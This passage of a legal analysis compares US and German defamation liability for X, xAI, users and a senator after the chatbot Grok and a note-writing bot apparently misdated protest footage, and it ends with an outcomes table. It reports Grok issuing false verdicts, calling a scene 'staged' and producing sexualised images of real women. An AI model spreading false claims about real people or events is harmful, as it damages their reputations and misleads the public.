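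A less well-known rule would probably protect him from liability. When federal employees, including members of Congress, commit a civil wrong in the course of their jobs, the claim becomes one against the United States. The government has not agreed to be sued for libel, and the same statute excludes claims for misrepresentation and interference with contracts, so renaming the claim would not help.

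Warren has benefited from this rule. In *Does v. Haaland* (2020), high school students sued her and Representative Deb Haaland over posts about the students' encounter with a Native American activist at the Lincoln Memorial. The Sixth Circuit upheld the dismissal because commenting on public events for constituents was part of the legislators' work.

A claimant could argue that Cruz was posting as a politician seeking votes rather than as a senator. But courts take a broad view of what a legislator's job includes. In 2006 the appeals court in Washington applied the rule to a congressman who had told a reporter that an American Muslim organisation was a fundraising arm of Hezbollah and that living near its office had strained his marriage.

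A German member of parliament would have no comparable protection, because Article 46 of the Basic Law covers only what members say in the Bundestag and its committees, and excludes deliberate slander even there. Someone in Warren's position could seek an order against the claim that she had knowingly shared old footage, though German courts allow harsh language in political disputes. A claim by the channel would still fail, because the accusation was not about the channel.

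### What a quick correction changes

A correction does not undo a publication, but in the United States a prompt correction weakens the case for actual malice. Grok's quick retractions would therefore help xAI. Google, however, has to answer James Keene's allegation, reported in Bot Mutiny, that the company failed to correct false claims about him for seventeen months.

Under Texas law, a claimant must request a correction before suing, unless the defendant has already issued one, and forfeits punitive damages by waiting more than 90 days after learning of the statement to request it. The correction should appear in the same way as the original or be likely to reach substantially the same audience. Grok's retractions probably fall short, because the bot gave them to users who came back with evidence, and people who had seen the earlier replies, or a screenshot on Facebook, may never have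 known. X could do better by posting a correction under every wrong reply, since it knows where they all are.

In Germany, a voluntary correction does not by itself prevent an injunction, as Google found in Munich. A claimant who proves that the statement is false can also demand a published correction if the damage continues, which may matter more to a news channel than compensation.

### A freelance photographer and a person in the picture

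If a freelance drone pilot had filmed the Boston crowd and her name were on the clip, a verdict that the footage was from 2017 would come much closer to accusing her of cheating a client. The rule that defeats MSNBC's claim also wouldn't apply to her, because a private person usually has to prove only negligence. xAI would have to explain why Grok apparently relied on a note that X's own system had not approved.

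xAI might say that the controversy had made her a public figure. *Hutchinson* helps her here as well, since the Supreme Court held that the senator could not create a defence by making the scientist notorious through his own attack. She would need a client who dropped her, or some other actual injury, and an expert whose fee could exceed her loss. German law would treat her much like the channel, but judges would find it easier to accept that the verdict was about her.

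A marcher in the picture could hardly base a claim on a wrong year, since having attended a rally in 2017 harms nobody's reputation. The claim would be stronger if the chatbot called the scene staged. The bloodied survivor of the Bondi shooting could sue in the United States as a private person, prove negligence and recover for distress as well as damage to his reputation. xAI would argue that "staged" was only an opinion. Quinn Emanuel reports that plaintiffs in a class action against xAI are already using defamation law over false impressions of people in pictures, arguing that Grok's sexualised images suggested that women had really posed that way.

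Some states also recognise "false light", a privacy claim for highly offensive false impressions, but Texas does not, so X's choice of Texas law could matter. In Germany he could obtain a court order to stop the violation and, if it was serious and xAI was at fault, compensation for the injury to his dignity. German courts generally do not award this compensation to companies.

### Likely outcomes

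The results below assume that the claimant sued in time. The first seven rows concern the broadcaster's own claims.

| Defendant | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Operator of the note-writing bot | Claim fails without proof of actual malice; the note did not name the channel | Order to stop possible if the date implies deceit |
| xAI, for Grok's replies | Section 230 probably no defence; claim fails on actual malice | Order to stop likely if Grok alleged deceit, doubtful if it gave only a year |
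| X, for users' notes and posts | Section 230 bars the claim | X must act after a specific complaint |
| User who asked a genuine question | No liability, because a question is not an accusation | Same result |
| User who posted only the screenshot | Section 230 bars the claim | Depends on whether the user adopted the claim and whether a date implies deceit |
| User who added a charge of fraud | Best claim; depends on actual malice | Order to stop likely; damages need fault and loss |
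| Senator | Claim fails because he did not mention the channel; probably immune anyway | No immunity for posts, but the channel is not the target |
| xAI, sued by a credited freelance | Winnable on negligence, if she can prove an injury and afford an expert | Order to stop fairly likely |
| xAI, sued by a person it called an actor | Winnable on negligence, unless "staged" is an opinion | Order to stop likely; compensation if the violation is serious |

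Nobody in the table could sue over the harm to the public. Organisers put the Boston crowd at 125,000, and a false date persuaded some people that it had never gathered. Villanueva calls this damage "informational injury" and looks to regulators to address it, because a reader who believes a false verdict has usually not lost money or been insulted. The commenters in Alaska who then doubted coverage of the Anchorage protest had no claim against anyone, and neither did the journalists who had covered it, since no chatbot had mentioned them.
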